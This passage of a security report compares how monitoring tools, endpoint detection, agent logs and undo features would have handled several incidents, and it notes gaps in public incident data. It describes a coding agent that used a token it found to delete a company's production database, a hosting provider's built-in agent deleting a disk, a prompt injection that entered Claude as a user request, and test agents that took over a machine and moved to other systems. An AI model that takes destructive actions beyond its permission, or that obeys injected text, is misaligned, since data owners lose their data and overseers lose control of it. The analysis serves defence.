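Darktrace, a security company, detected the Drift attacker with software that watches activity in cloud applications, much as a CASB does in connected mode. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) reports that on 17 August the software flagged a login at one customer from an unusual address while the account's user was active elsewhere. At another customer the next day, the attacker logged in, queried the records, started an export and sent a deletion request within one minute. The software suggested disabling the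 account, but the customer's settings required confirmation from a person, who can't be expected to respond that quickly.

Cloudflare had much more time. About four and a half days passed between the attacker's first login and the export, so acting on an alert about that login within a day could have prevented the main loss. A company might reasonably let its CASB disable an integration's account automatically but require confirmation for employees' accounts, because locking a clerk out of every system on payment day is a bigger problem than stopping a chatbot for an hour.

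A proxy would have recorded PocketOS's deletion request if it had captured traffic from the developer's computer. In the ShadowPrompt case, a proxy could have recorded the visit to the malicious page and the requests that followed, although those requests would have looked like the employee's own. OpenAI's test servers would normally have been outside a CASB's coverage.

#### Endpoint detection and response

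EDR would probably have recorded the full PocketOS deletion command and shown Cursor among the processes that led to it. It probably wouldn't have blocked the command, because developers routinely send web requests to their company's hosting provider. The command contained the token, so the security log would have stored a working credential. After an incident like this, a company should revoke the token even if the agent is no longer running.

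The Drift attacker did not touch customers' computers, and Foulger agrees that endpoint protection was ineffective. ShadowPrompt ran inside Chrome, so the records would have shown a browser working normally.

EDR was more likely to record OpenAI's test agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they took control of a machine inside the company and moved to other systems, which EDR rules are designed to catch. The title also suggests that a record may not be enough, because somebody has to recognise the signs and act on them.

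#### Agent logs

Cursor's log could show what Crane had asked for, where the agent found the token and which command it ran. It would be far better evidence of whether anyone had requested the deletion than the agent's later explanation. Drift's own records would have been of little use, because the attacker accessed Salesforce directly.

With ShadowPrompt, the attacker's text entered Claude as a request from the user, so an agent log that saved it would probably have attributed it to the user. After such an attack, the log that could clear the clerk in the invoice case could wrongly implicate her. An investigator would have to compare it with her browsing history or the proxy's records to see whether she had opened an unfamiliar page just before the request appeared.

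#### Measures outside the table

An undo function would have helped PocketOS as much as any of the six controls. If Railway's 48-hour recovery period had covered deletions made through the API in April, Crane could have restored the database on Friday afternoon, whether a person or an agent had deleted it. The accounting equivalent is the hold on payments to a new account.

Vetting the vendor would not have excluded Drift. An executive at one customer told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. An accurate inventory would have helped more once the theft was known. Salesloft cancelled the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had used API keys to connect Drift to other applications had to revoke those keys themselves, and could do so only if they knew which applications they had connected.

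### What published incidents leave out

Only a few of the 24 marks are based on controls that were running at the time, mainly Okta's address restriction, Darktrace's monitoring and OpenAI's restricted network. The others are inferences from how each control works. Another analyst could fairly mark PocketOS's site limits as "missed", assuming the agent needed Railway's API.

Published incidents are not a fair sample of the incidents companies experience. Google counted more than 700 organisations that might be affected by the Drift theft, but The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that 22 companies, about 3 per cent, had publicly confirmed they were. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and others may have told only their customers. The companies that published detailed accounts include security and network firms, which had the staff to investigate and a commercial reason to show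 they had done so well.

The PocketOS deletion became known because its founder wrote a long public post. Similar cases may appear only in support forums. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo told Railway that its built-in agent had deleted a disk of data while investigating a connection error. Nobody can calculate how often agents do this from voluntary reports, because there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Public accounts of attacks that a control stopped are even rarer, and Okta's is an exception.

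Incident databases inherit these gaps and add errors. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* correctly dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April, but a press report in the same database gives "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss in a summary labelled as AI-generated, although Railway says it recovered everything.

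Accounts from the people involved also change. Google's first report on Drift, on 26 August 2025, concerned only Salesforce connections, but two days later Google told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. A company that acted only on the first report would have left other connections open.

None of the four cases resembles the invoice theft, which could happen without anyone reporting it as an AI incident. The supplier would complain about a missing payment, the accounting system would show the clerk's name, and the manufacturer might record the theft as ordinary invoice fraud.
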